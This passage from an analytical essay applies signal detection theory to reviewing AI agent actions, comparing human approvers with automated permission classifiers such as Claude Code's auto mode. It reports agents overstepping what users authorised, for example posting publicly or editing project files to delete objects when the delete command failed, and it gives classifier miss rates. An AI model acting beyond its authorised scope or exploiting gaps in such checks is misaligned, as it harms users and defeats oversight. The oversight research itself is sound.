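These differences could produce the whole gap even if sensitivity were the same. Suppose users have a d' of 0.8 for plans, as in the illustration for commands. Suppose also that 30% of plans are unsuitable, and that accepting one of those is about twice as bad as rejecting a good one. The best criterion is then about 0.13. At that point users would reject 60% of the unsuitable plans and 30% of the good ones, or 39% of all plans. To find out whether users judge plans better than commands, someone would have to plant faults in some plans, leave others sound, and measure how often users reject each kind.

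### Studies that measured both rates

A few recent studies measured both H and F. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who decided on every action rejected 142 of the 238 excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so H was 60% and F was 6%. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, which would cost 20 cents at $1.50 a minute.

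*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, with hit rates of 29%, 41% and 55% when the rating was wrong by two, three and four points, so d' rose from 0.7 to 1.4 with error size.

| Study | H | F | d' | x | At p = 0.1%, free review beats approve-all if L exceeds |
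|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (F borrowed from ordinary use) | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 220B |
| *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 230B |
| Yan | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 100B |

The experts in *EduPanel* caught more than three times the share of errors that Anthropic's testers did, but their false alarm rate was also about three times as high, so their break-even point is almost the same. They might do worse at a real approval step, where disagreeing with a bad action but letting it run counts as a miss. *EduPanel* counted expressing disagreement as a hit, and the experts rarely revised their own ratings afterwards.

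Yan's participants had the highest d', but they worked under favourable conditions. They made only 18 decisions, read plain descriptions instead of commands, and knew their job was to supervise the agent. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Their criterion would probably be higher in a job where one action in a thousand was bad.

Participants also stopped the seven excessive actions at very different rates. They stopped 79% of the attempts to post publicly about the user's trip, but only 12% of the calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Many participants may have thought the call was helpful even though nobody had asked for it. Without the airport call, H would be 68% and d' would be 2.0.

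Because the 238 decisions cover only seven different actions, treating them as independent overstates the precision of the estimate of H. It gives a 95% interval of 53% to 66%, whereas treating the seven actions as a sample of all the excessive actions an agent might take widens the interval to roughly 40% to 80%. Similarly, an organisation that plants the same dangerous command a hundred times will learn precisely how often its reviewers catch that command, but little about how often they catch other commands. It would learn more by planting many different commands, even if each reviewer saw only a few of them.

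## How reviewers respond to base rates, stakes and presentation

The formula for β* gives how far a reviewer should move her criterion when bad actions become rarer or more harmful. In experiments, people usually move it in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers call this "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list studies that found it in quality control, military target detection, dental image reading and many laboratory tasks.

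### Sluggish beta

In 1981, Healy and Kubovy reported an experiment in which they could calculate the best criterion exactly. Participants saw five-digit numbers that stood for people's heights and judged whether each belonged to a man or a woman. The two distributions were normal, with a d' of 1. Healy and Kubovy varied how common each sex was, how much each correct answer paid, or both. In every version, participants placed their criterion between the best one and the neutral point, where β is 1. They came closer to the best criterion when the base rate changed than when the payments changed, even though the best β was the same in both cases.

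One explanation is that people want to be right as well as to earn money. If men are three times as common as women, leaning towards "man" earns more and gives more right answers. If the two are equally common but a correct "man" pays three times as much, leaning towards "man" earns more but gives more wrong answers, so people lean that way less.

*The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports a luggage-screening experiment in which students looked at X-ray images of bags for four seconds each and clicked on any threat they saw. They got feedback after every image but weren't told how common threats were. Over 400 images, a group for whom half of the bags contained threats found 75% of them, with false alarms on about 11% of the safe bags. A group for whom a fifth of the bags contained threats found 57%, with false alarms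 on about 6%.

Those averages give a β of 1.7 for the first group and 3.4 for the second. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, β* is 1 when half the bags contain a threat and 4 when a fifth do, so β should have quadrupled between the groups, but it only doubled. This calculation is rough because it treats each group of twelve as one person, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

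The base rate in training also affected later performance. When both groups viewed 100 more images with threats in a fifth of the bags, those who had trained on the higher base rate still found more of the threats, 78% compared with 72%. A second study changed the threats after training. Students who had trained only on bags with threats then raised false alarms on 42% of safe bags, compared with 2% for those who had trained at the realistic rate. A company that trains its reviewers only on dangerous commands may see a similar rise in false alarms.

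Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, investigated why people set suboptimal criteria. Each participant first chose between gambles, which measured how that person weighed probabilities and money. Participants also searched for a faint pattern that appeared at one of two places on a screen, and the probability and reward attached to each place varied. Their criteria were not optimal even by their own weights, so distorted weights did not account for the errors. The slope of the gain at the neutral criterion did predict the errors. People moved their criterion further when the first step away from neutral would bring a larger improvement.

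For an approval step, the expected saving from raising a neutral criterion slightly, per unit of movement, is

φ(d'/2) × [(1 − p)B − pL]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The bracket is the expected loss from blocking everything minus the expected loss from approving everything. It comes to 48 cents for the source-file read and −$8.10 for the branch deletion, where the minus sign means that the criterion should fall. A developer who behaved like these participants would therefore adjust more for deletions than for file reads. But file reads call for the larger adjustment. With a d' of 1, her best criterion is 3.2 for a file read and −1.7 for a deletion. She would end up stopping too many harmless reads because each mistake costs too little to notice.

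### Missing what is rare

Other research appears to show people reacting too much to rarity. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of baggage for targets. According to Madhavan and colleagues, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

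Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists read a set of 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, and also saw the same cases in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% of the cancers in the sitting and 30% in the clinic, according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2011). Wolfe warned against treating 30% as the hospital's usual error rate because the set contained many difficult cases, but the comparison is still informative because the cancers were the same in both settings.

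A fourfold rise in misses is consistent with sluggish beta. The next table compares the misses in Wolfe's results with those of someone whose criterion minimizes errors. Wolfe's participants made too few false alarms to estimate d' well, so the table uses two plausible values.

| Images with a target | Misses in the experiment | Misses at the best criterion, d' = 3 | Misses at the best criterion, d' = 3.5 |
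|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% | 33% |

Under either assumption, misses would have risen more if people had used the best criterion. The low-prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of targets than they do at a higher base rate, and sluggish beta means that they shift their criterion less than the formula prescribes. Both can occur together, because people can shift their criterion far enough to quadruple misses and still stop short of x*.

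Missing more targets when they are rare is therefore a mistake only if misses are bad enough compared with false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, missing 30% of targets minimises expected loss if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm (for a d' of 3) or 1.4 times as bad (for a d' of 3.5). A missed tumour or weapon is surely more than five times as bad. If a miss were 99 times as bad, β* would be 1 and the best miss rate would be 7% (for a d' of 3) or 4% (for a d' of 3.5), the same as when half of the images contain a target and the two errors are equally bad.

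### A shifted criterion or a wandering mind

Most of the evidence indicates that the low-prevalence effect comes from a change in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. Participants' criteria were 1.8 standard deviations higher at the lower base rates (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as novices' did.

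The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, since small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Few of the studies tested base rates below 1%, where many approval steps may operate.

Feedback is another reason for caution. The criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies where participants learned after each trial whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated confirmation that no target was present teaches people how rare targets are. They describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity raised the criterion only when participants got feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as examples of the rare category.

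Most developers get little feedback about their approvals, because the harm from a bad one may surface weeks later or never. Laboratory results could therefore exaggerate how far developers' criteria rise when bad commands are rare, and a few developers may grow suspicious of increasingly mild commands. But radiologists in a clinic also seldom learn right away whether they were correct, and they still missed a larger share of abnormalities when these were rare.

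In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials and measured how often the searchers' minds wandered.

Lapses in attention lower a reviewer's measured d', whereas a higher criterion alone does not. A reviewer who rejects 93% of bad actions and 2% of good ones has a d' of 3.5. If her attention lapses on a quarter of the prompts and she approves those unread, both rates fall by a quarter, to 70% and 1.5%, and her measured d' falls to 2.7. The pooled studies found no reliable fall in d', which counts against lapses as the main cause, though their interval includes a modest fall.

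Some misses happen when people see the target but answer "no" out of habit. Madhavan and colleagues describe an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff (2007) that let people correct their previous answer, and many of the misses turned out to be errors of this kind. An approval screen that waited a few seconds before running a command, with a button to cancel, might let reviewers correct some of these errors.

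Planted targets can also help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer rare targets when the experiment included extra trials with known targets and gave feedback on them. The benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the one people later had to find. If an organisation plants only deletions, its reviewers will probably get better at catching deletions but improve less at catching leaked passwords. Planting is also likely to increase false alarms, so it makes sense only when the reviewers' criterion is too high.

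### When rarity and harm pull in opposite directions

People respond less to payoffs than to base rates, and this is most damaging when bad actions are rare but very harmful. If one action in a thousand is bad, L is $10,000 and B is $10, rarity and harm cancel out, so β* is 1 and a reviewer with a d' of 1 should catch 69% of the bad actions.

Now suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, she makes half the adjustment that rarity calls for and a third of the adjustment that the costs call for. Her β is then 3.2. She catches 26% of the bad actions, and her review saves $2.08 per action instead of $3.83, before counting her time. Her criterion is too high, even though she reacts too little to both rarity and costs. The fractions are invented, but any reviewer who gives more weight to rarity than to harm will err in this direction.

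Higher stakes do have some effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward weakened the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found the same for people's own motivation to do well. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, false feedback that exaggerated people's misses pushed the criterion so low that the usual effect reversed. An employer could give its reviewers similar feedback, but that would deceive them, and the added false alarms could do more harm than the misses. Telling reviewers the real values of p, L and B would be more honest and give them a better target.

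### What the Scale X game can show

The largest collection of human decisions about agent commands comes from the browser game that Wauters published on his site, Scale X. By August 2026 the game had recorded more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions to approve or deny a command. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them.

Players differed widely in how suspicious they had to be before blocking a command. Seven per cent approved every command. 35% caught every threat, but only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The safe commands that players most often blocked included one that pointed a package manager at an internal server (59%) and one that freed a network port (43%).

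Wauters reports a mean accuracy of 66.3% but no overall false-alarm rate, and he doesn't say whether the accuracy figure covers safe commands as well as threats. If it does, players blocked about 34% of safe commands, which gives a d' of about 0.8 and a criterion of almost zero. Anthropic's testers had the same d' and a criterion of 1.5, if we assume their false-alarm rate matched the rate in ordinary use. On these figures, the players caught far more threats (67% compared with 13.6%) because they were more willing to reject commands, not because they were better at telling threats from safe commands.

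That comparison rests on two assumed false-alarm rates and two different sets of commands, but it matches what the theory predicts. The game's players had been warned about threats, and a third of the commands they saw were dangerous, whereas the testers thought they were in a coding study. If the players kept the same d' but raised their criterion to 1, they would miss 72% of threats instead of a third.

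The one-in-three figure therefore cannot be used to predict results in a workplace where one command in a thousand is bad. The players were also volunteers with no project to protect, and many had probably read about the game on a forum for programmers. Playing against the clock may have made them careless, and misses rose again towards the end of each game. The game cannot show how people's behaviour changes as threats become rarer, because the proportion of threats stayed about the same.

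It is better at ranking threats, since players saw all of them under similar conditions.

| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading credentials or other files outside the task | 35.0% |

Players missed attempts to read credentials three times as often as they missed obviously destructive actions. Reviewers at work may miss the two in a different order, because threats also differ in how rare they are.

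In Airport Scanner, a phone game about baggage screening, players looked for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the underlying paper, draws on millions of trials. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise, which could explain some of the gap.

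The effect of rarity depends on how often each kind of item appears, not on how common threats are overall. A reviewer who often sees over-broad deletions may therefore catch those reliably but miss the first attempt to upload a customer database.

### An AI reviewer that knows the prices

Experimenters can tell an AI reviewer the exact base rate and stakes and see whether it follows the formula. The results are evidence about machines, not people. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer's instructions counted three minutes for looking up each of the nine figures in a financial brief and ten hours (600 minutes) for each error it missed. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

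When told that 2% of the briefs had errors, the reviewer checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, where checking and not checking were almost equally worthwhile, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. It checked some but not all of the figures in only 4% of all reviews. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so partial checks had some value, and the reviewer responded too sharply to the base rate rather than too sluggishly.

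Lijo told the reviewing model that 3% of briefs had errors, when 30% did. Every error the model missed was in a brief where it hadn't looked at any line that would have exposed the error. Whenever it did look at such a line, it corrected the error. The false base rate changed how much evidence the model gathered but had no visible effect on how it judged that evidence. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

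A leading account of visual search, as Caruso and colleagues describe it, makes a similar distinction for people between the threshold for calling something a target and the threshold for giving up the search. At an approval step, a reviewer who believes bad actions are rare may require stronger evidence before rejecting, and she may also stop reading sooner. Stopping sooner lowers her d', so telling her to be stricter will not restore it unless she also reads more. Lijo's experiment cannot show whether people respond this way, and it provides little evidence about rare errors even for machines, since none of the briefs in the 2% condition contained an error.

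### How presentation moves d' and the criterion

The audit study by Chen and colleagues varied only the presentation, keeping the base rate and the evidence fixed. Its reviewers were also machines, five language models that judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came alone, and others came with a short summary of the assistant's work, a detailed account of how it had checked each requirement, or a detailed account that also claimed to have verified the broken requirement. The table pools the five models.

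| Account of the work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-next-80b was the most susceptible model, and its false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Anthropic models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Because hit rates were already near 100%, the d' values, unlike the rise in false alarms, depend heavily on the correction for perfect scores and could hide a real change in sensitivity.

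Half of the tests also labelled each customer review with the restaurant it described. In the unlabelled tests, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for false alarms were that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. They never gave this reason when the reviews were labelled. With labels, Qwen's false-alarm rate still rose as the accounts grew longer, from 25% with no account to 65% with the most elaborate one, compared with 96% for the most elaborate account without labels. Its stated confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong, averaging 94% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it rightly accepted one.

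At an approval step where one action in a thousand is bad, the pooled change would greatly affect how large L must be for a free review to beat approving everything. L must be more than about 390 times B with a 39% false-alarm rate, and more than about 600 times B with a 60% rate.

Presentation also affects people, though the direction varies. In Benk and Miller's study, an AI recommendation lowered participants' criterion without significantly changing their d'. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment varied the information participants received beforehand, and another varied the design of the display. Both significantly changed how well participants found the errors.

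Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, gave people an automated aid for a quick visual judgement, with targets either common or rare. Visual supports raised people's sensitivity but slowed them down, and did not remove their response bias. At an approval step, that means a higher d' and a higher k. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.1%, L of $1,000 and B of $10, raising d' from 1 to 2 increased the best possible gain by 27 cents per action. That pays for about 11 seconds of the reviewer's time at $1.50 a minute, so a display that adds 20 seconds to each review would not be worth using.

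A warning seems to help more when it shows where to look. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment in which people searched for one longer line among 16, arranged in four groups. People responded too little to a cue that a longer line might be present, another case of sluggish beta. The cue helped them only when it indicated which group to check. An approval prompt could likewise highlight the option that overrides a safety check, instead of marking the whole command as risky.

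Evidence on the screen helps only if the reviewer looks at it. The threat that Scale X players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. They missed it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code. The commands differed in other ways, so the familiar name may not account for the whole gap. But showing the script itself in the prompt, instead of its name, would put the evidence where players were already looking.

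## Human reviewer, automated check, or both

A better display raises the reviewer's d' but leaves the decision with her. An organisation can also hand the decision to an automated check, or show her the check's result before she decides.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should do a detection task. Their method needs the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. At an approval step, the person is the better choice when

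p(H_person − H_machine)L > (1 − p)(F_person − F_machine)B + k_person − k_machine

The left side is the extra harm she prevents by catching more bad actions. The right side is the loss from the extra good actions she stops, plus the extra cost of her time.

In the invoice example, p is 1%, L is $2,600 and B is $30. Elena catches 90% of bad payments, stops 5% of good ones and costs $4.50 per review. If an automated check for invoices had the rates that Anthropic published for Claude Code's classifier, a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and cost almost nothing to run, it would be better than Elena by $4.05 per invoice. Her higher hit rate would save $1.82, but her extra false alarms would cost $1.37 and her time $4.50.

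If Elena's time were free, she would be better than the machine by 45 cents. When time costs nothing, a detector with both a higher hit rate (H) and a higher false-alarm rate (F) than another is better only if the difference in H divided by the difference in F exceeds β*. Here that ratio is 1.5, and β* for the invoice is 1.1. If only one payment in a thousand were bad, β* would be 11.5, and the machine would be better even if Elena's time were free.

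The same rule can compare two versions of an automated check. Claude Code's classifier has a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that re-examines what the first flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage raised misses to 17% and cut false alarms to 0.4%. The first stage alone would be the better check only if β* were below 1.3. At a base rate of one in a thousand, L would have to be more than about 780 times B.

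These rates are less certain than they look. The 17% comes from 52 actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic also cites the roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, that include a block as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of a block even if every action is good.

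### A person who also sees the machine's verdict

Meyer and Kuchar model a person who has her own evidence and also sees whether a machine has flagged the case. The flag changes the odds that the action is bad before she weighs anything else, so she needs two criteria:

After a flag: β = β* × F_machine/H_machine

After no flag: β = β* × (1 − F_machine)/(1 − H_machine)

In their example, the person and the machine each have a d' of 1 and β* is 0.5. The machine's threshold is low, so it flags 79% of bad cases and 42% of good ones. Without the machine, the person's best criterion is −0.69. With it, she should use −1.32 after a flag and +0.31 otherwise. The ratio between her two values of β depends only on the machine's hit and false-alarm rates, not on her own skill or how bad each kind of mistake is.

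If the machine is much better than the reviewer, her own evidence should rarely change its decision. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad, L is 100 times B, and the machine has the classifier's published rates. Her β should then be 0.05 after a flag and 59 after no flag. A reviewer with d' = 1 would release about 0.6% of the good actions the machine flagged and stop almost none of the actions it passed.

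Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity that such a pair can reach. Two detectors with a d' of 1 reach about 1.3 together. A person with a d' of 1 gains almost nothing from a machine with 0.5, since the pair reaches only 1.08. She also adds almost nothing to a machine with a d' of 2, because that pair reaches only 2.06. Their approximation for the pair is

d'_pair ≈ √(d'_person² + d'_machine² − 0.3 × d'_person × d'_machine)

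The formula fails when one member's d' is less than 0.3 times the other's, because it then gives a value below that of the better member alone. If the machine reported its exact level of suspicion instead of a yes or no, the third term would disappear, and the pair's d' could reach 1.41 with a machine whose d' is 1 and 2.24 with a machine whose d' is 2.

In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, L of $1,000 and B of $10, adding the person to an equally good machine is worth $1.01 per action, which pays for about 40 seconds of her time. Adding her to the machine with a d' of 2 is worth 13 cents, which pays for about five seconds.

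Those gains require the reviewer to give the machine's verdict exactly the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar measure her trust by comparing how far she moves her criterion between flagged and unflagged cases with how far she should move it. The table applies their model with β* at 1, the machine's criterion at the midpoint, and the reviewer's own d' at 1. Each entry is the combined d' of the reviewer and the machine.

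| How far she moves her criterion | Machine's d' is 0.5 | Machine's d' is 1 | Machine's d' is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (she ignores the machine) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half as far as she should | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| Exactly as far as she should | 1.08 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| Three times as far as she should | 0.87 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| She always follows the machine | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If a reviewer gives the best automated check half the weight it deserves, the two together do worse than the check would alone. If she gives the worst check three times the weight it deserves, they do worse than she would alone. When the reviewer and the check are equally good, giving the check the wrong weight loses the benefit of combining them, but the pair still does at least as well as either alone.

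### A 70% aid and a 60% user

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reach a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. Their aid is right 70% of the time, and its user is right 60% of the time when she works alone. She knows that the aid makes mistakes, so she considers each piece of advice and accepts it half the time. When she rejects it, she has less time to work out her own answer and is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of cases, which is worse than either alone.

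The example assumes that the user is as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. Lehner and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that otherwise the weaker problem solver would have to spot the stronger one's errors before doing any work on the problem. The lost time accounts for the rest of the drop in accuracy. If the user's accuracy stayed at 60% after a rejection, the pair's accuracy would reach 65%, still below the aid's.

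They then relax that assumption. If the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the pair is right 66% of the time. That is better than the user alone but worse than accepting all the advice. By the same formula, the user would have to accept 78% of the right advice and reject 78% of the wrong advice to match the aid.

An approval step leaves less room for error, because there are only two verdicts and overruling a right one always produces a wrong one. A reviewer who overruled a machine at random half of the time would be right 50% of the time, however good the machine was. But the assumption is harder to defend here, because the developer who asked for old branches to be deleted knows which ones she meant and may recognise a wrong verdict at once from information no machine had.

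### How far people fall short

People in experiments use a machine's advice, but inefficiently. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. Participants' sensitivity was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models and well short of the ideal. Participants did about equally well whether the aid gave a plain or a graded verdict, although the extra information in a graded verdict should help in theory.

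Making an aid more reliable does not ensure that people rely on it enough. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a detection task with and without an aid, varying the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability. Aided performance always fell short of the best possible, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Participants did not increase their reliance enough when relying on the aid would have helped them most.

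This is another case of sluggish beta, here in response to a machine's verdict instead of a base rate. In the older studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, people doing simulated production tasks also gave too little weight to valid warnings, but they kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. Trusting a good machine too little and a poor one too much are the errors that cause the largest losses in the table above.

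One way to avoid this problem is to collect the two opinions separately. *Beyond AI advice* compared ordinary advice-taking with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. Its ten datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. Tiebreakers were worse at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, and overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice-taking.

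An approval step could copy this by hiding the machine's verdict until the reviewer had given hers. But it would need one person to review every action and a second to settle each disagreement, which arose in about a third of cases. The procedure is also a majority vote, which works badly when the people rarely reject anything. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, and the machine caught 89%, a majority of the three would catch only 23%, assuming independent errors, because the two people would often outvote the machine.

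### The commands that the classifier missed

Meyer and Kuchar's best cases assume that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's once we know whether the action is good or bad. They warn that the two are often correlated in practice, which reduces the benefit of combining them. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 testers one planted dangerous command, and the classifier judged the same commands, so the results can be used to check for this correlation.

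| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5.2%. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Because there were so few catches, the 95% interval for the 5.2% is wide, from 2.4% to 10.8%, but it excludes the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6%. Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous.

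Suppose an organisation has a person review everything the classifier allows. On these commands, the hit rate would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%. In ordinary work, the reviewer would also face a much lower base rate. If one action in a thousand is bad to begin with, about one in 9,000 is bad after the classifier. At a hit rate of 5.2%, she would review about 175,000 actions for each bad one she stopped. If she rejected 3% of good actions, the rate borrowed earlier from ordinary use, she would also stop about 5,200 good ones. Even if her labour were free, her review would be worthwhile only if L were more than 5,200 times B. The corresponding figure for the testers without a classifier was 220. With independent errors, it would have been about 2,000 after the classifier, so most of the increase comes from the lower base rate and the rest from the overlap between the reviewer's and the classifier's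 errors.

A person could instead review only the commands the classifier blocks, with the power to release them. The base rate is far higher among blocked commands, but these testers would have released 800 of the 937 and brought the hit rate down to 13%. That forecast is too pessimistic, because the testers didn't know that a classifier had blocked the commands. Someone who did know should use a much lower criterion. Claude Code hands control to a person when blocks accumulate. The two-criteria formula implies that the prompts she then sees should state which action the classifier blocked and why, or she will judge them by the criterion she uses for routine commands.

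The testers may also be a poor guide to what the agent's own user could add. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the classifier's earlier tests, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which does not cover overwriting the code's shared history. Unlike the user, a paid tester does not know whether the user consented, so the tester's errors are more likely to overlap with the classifier's.

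### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared people and the classifier in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

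Unlike the experiment, these are real sessions with real consequences, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, it would produce the same figures even if harm were equally common in both. Comparing harm per session, or per action, would require the number of sessions the pipeline did not flag.

Users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so users who follow this advice put the sessions with the most potential for serious harm in the manual group. A difference in L and p between the groups could then be mistaken for a difference between reviewers.

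Sessions under manual approval can also include commands that no person saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. Auto mode suspends such rules. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from actions that nobody reviewed. That would be a good reason to prefer auto mode, but it would be little evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see. Auto mode sessions also tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm in each one and probably biases the comparison against auto mode.

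### Requests that leave the scope unstated

The classifier does far worse when a request doesn't make clear what it authorises. Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which a user asks an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or clean up branches. The authorised targets sit close to similar ones that the user did not authorise.

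The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of the bad ones went ahead, partly because auto mode does not check edits to files inside the project. Its hit rate on those edits is therefore zero. They made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were bad. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects instead.

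On the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it caught 29.7% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones, so its d' was about zero. Across all 253 actions, auto mode blocked 12% of bad actions and 9% of good ones in low-impact settings, and 25% of bad actions and 35% of good ones in high-impact settings. The classifier lowered its criterion where L was higher, as it should, but it didn't tell bad actions from good ones any better.

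Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to test the boundary of what the user had authorised. Their labels also came from a language model, though a human annotator who checked 50 of them agreed with 44.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three automated checks missed 54% to 93% of the bad actions, and none blocked bad actions significantly more often than good ones.

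Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only her own. The check then has the same evidence for a bad deletion as for a good one, as the reviewer of `make clean` did. So the benchmark's miss rates show that the classifier lacked the information that separates bad actions from good ones, and they are only weak evidence that it reasons badly.

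When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted the same actions, the checks improved on both rates at once.

| Product | H and F, original request | H and F, scope stated | d', scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% and 42% | 92% and 2% | 3.5 |
| Codex | 8% and 10% | 74–80% and 3% | 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 20% and 29% | 80% and 2% | 2.9 |

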